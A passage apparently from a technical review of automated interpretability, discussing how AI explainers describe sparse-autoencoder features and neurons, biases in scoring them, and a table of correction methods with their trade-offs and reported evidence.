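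Higher scores don't show whether an explainer has removed its errors or exchanged them, because the scorer may share its biases. Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia explanations as well, so it may give higher scores to explanations with the same habits. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that their trained explainer matched a human expert on automated metrics. That result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed, because the experts came last in Parkhamchuk and Payne's contest.

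Explainers of this kind also tend to miss a feature's effects on the output, even though the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's activations, determines those effects. The training explanations mostly describe what activates a feature, so the explainer learns to infer that from the decoder direction. It has no direct access to the encoder, which determines when the feature is active, so it may miss exceptions such as "mathematics, except algebra".

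### The trade-offs

| Correction | Error it reduces | Error it risks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | Too broad | Blaming the explanation when the SAE has split a concept | EleutherAI's explanations fell to about chance on the closest features |
| Tree-based revision | Too broad, missed meanings | Qualifications that a scorer misapplies | Ma and colleagues report better explanations; the risk is an inference from the human experts' scores |
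| Snippets from every activation level | Too specific | Empty generalities | Detection rose from 0.74 to 0.93 for the "buffer" feature and fell from 0.89 to 0.54 for the food feature |
| Several explanations per neuron (*NeuronScope*) | Missed meanings | Fragments that are too specific | Rewriting raised correlations by 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Semantic regexes | Unclear level of abstraction | Choosing the wrong level | About as accurate as ordinary English, and much shorter |
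| Agent guided by detection and fuzzing | False explanations, in some cases | Too broad, missed output effects | 81.6% for the agent and 83.8% for Delphi in Parkhamchuk and Payne's contest |
| Agent guided by its own test texts | Too broad | Too specific | Generation rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and prediction from 0.64 to 0.71 in *SAGE* |
| Separate output description | Missed output effects | Repairs that improve one score and weaken another | Output score of 66.7% for Liu and colleagues, 27.8% for TokenChange |
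| Training on the strongest activation | Too broad, false | Too specific | Best generation scores in all six of He and colleagues' comparisons; recall not measured |
| Reading the direction, without training | Unrepresentative snippets | Missing the exact word | 33 to 9 in favour of self-explanation under a loose standard, 20 to 21 under a strict one |
| Reading the direction, trained on existing explanations | Unrepresentative snippets, chance errors | Copying systematic errors | 52% to 80.5% agreement in *SAEVerbalizer*, by a measure that ignores scope |
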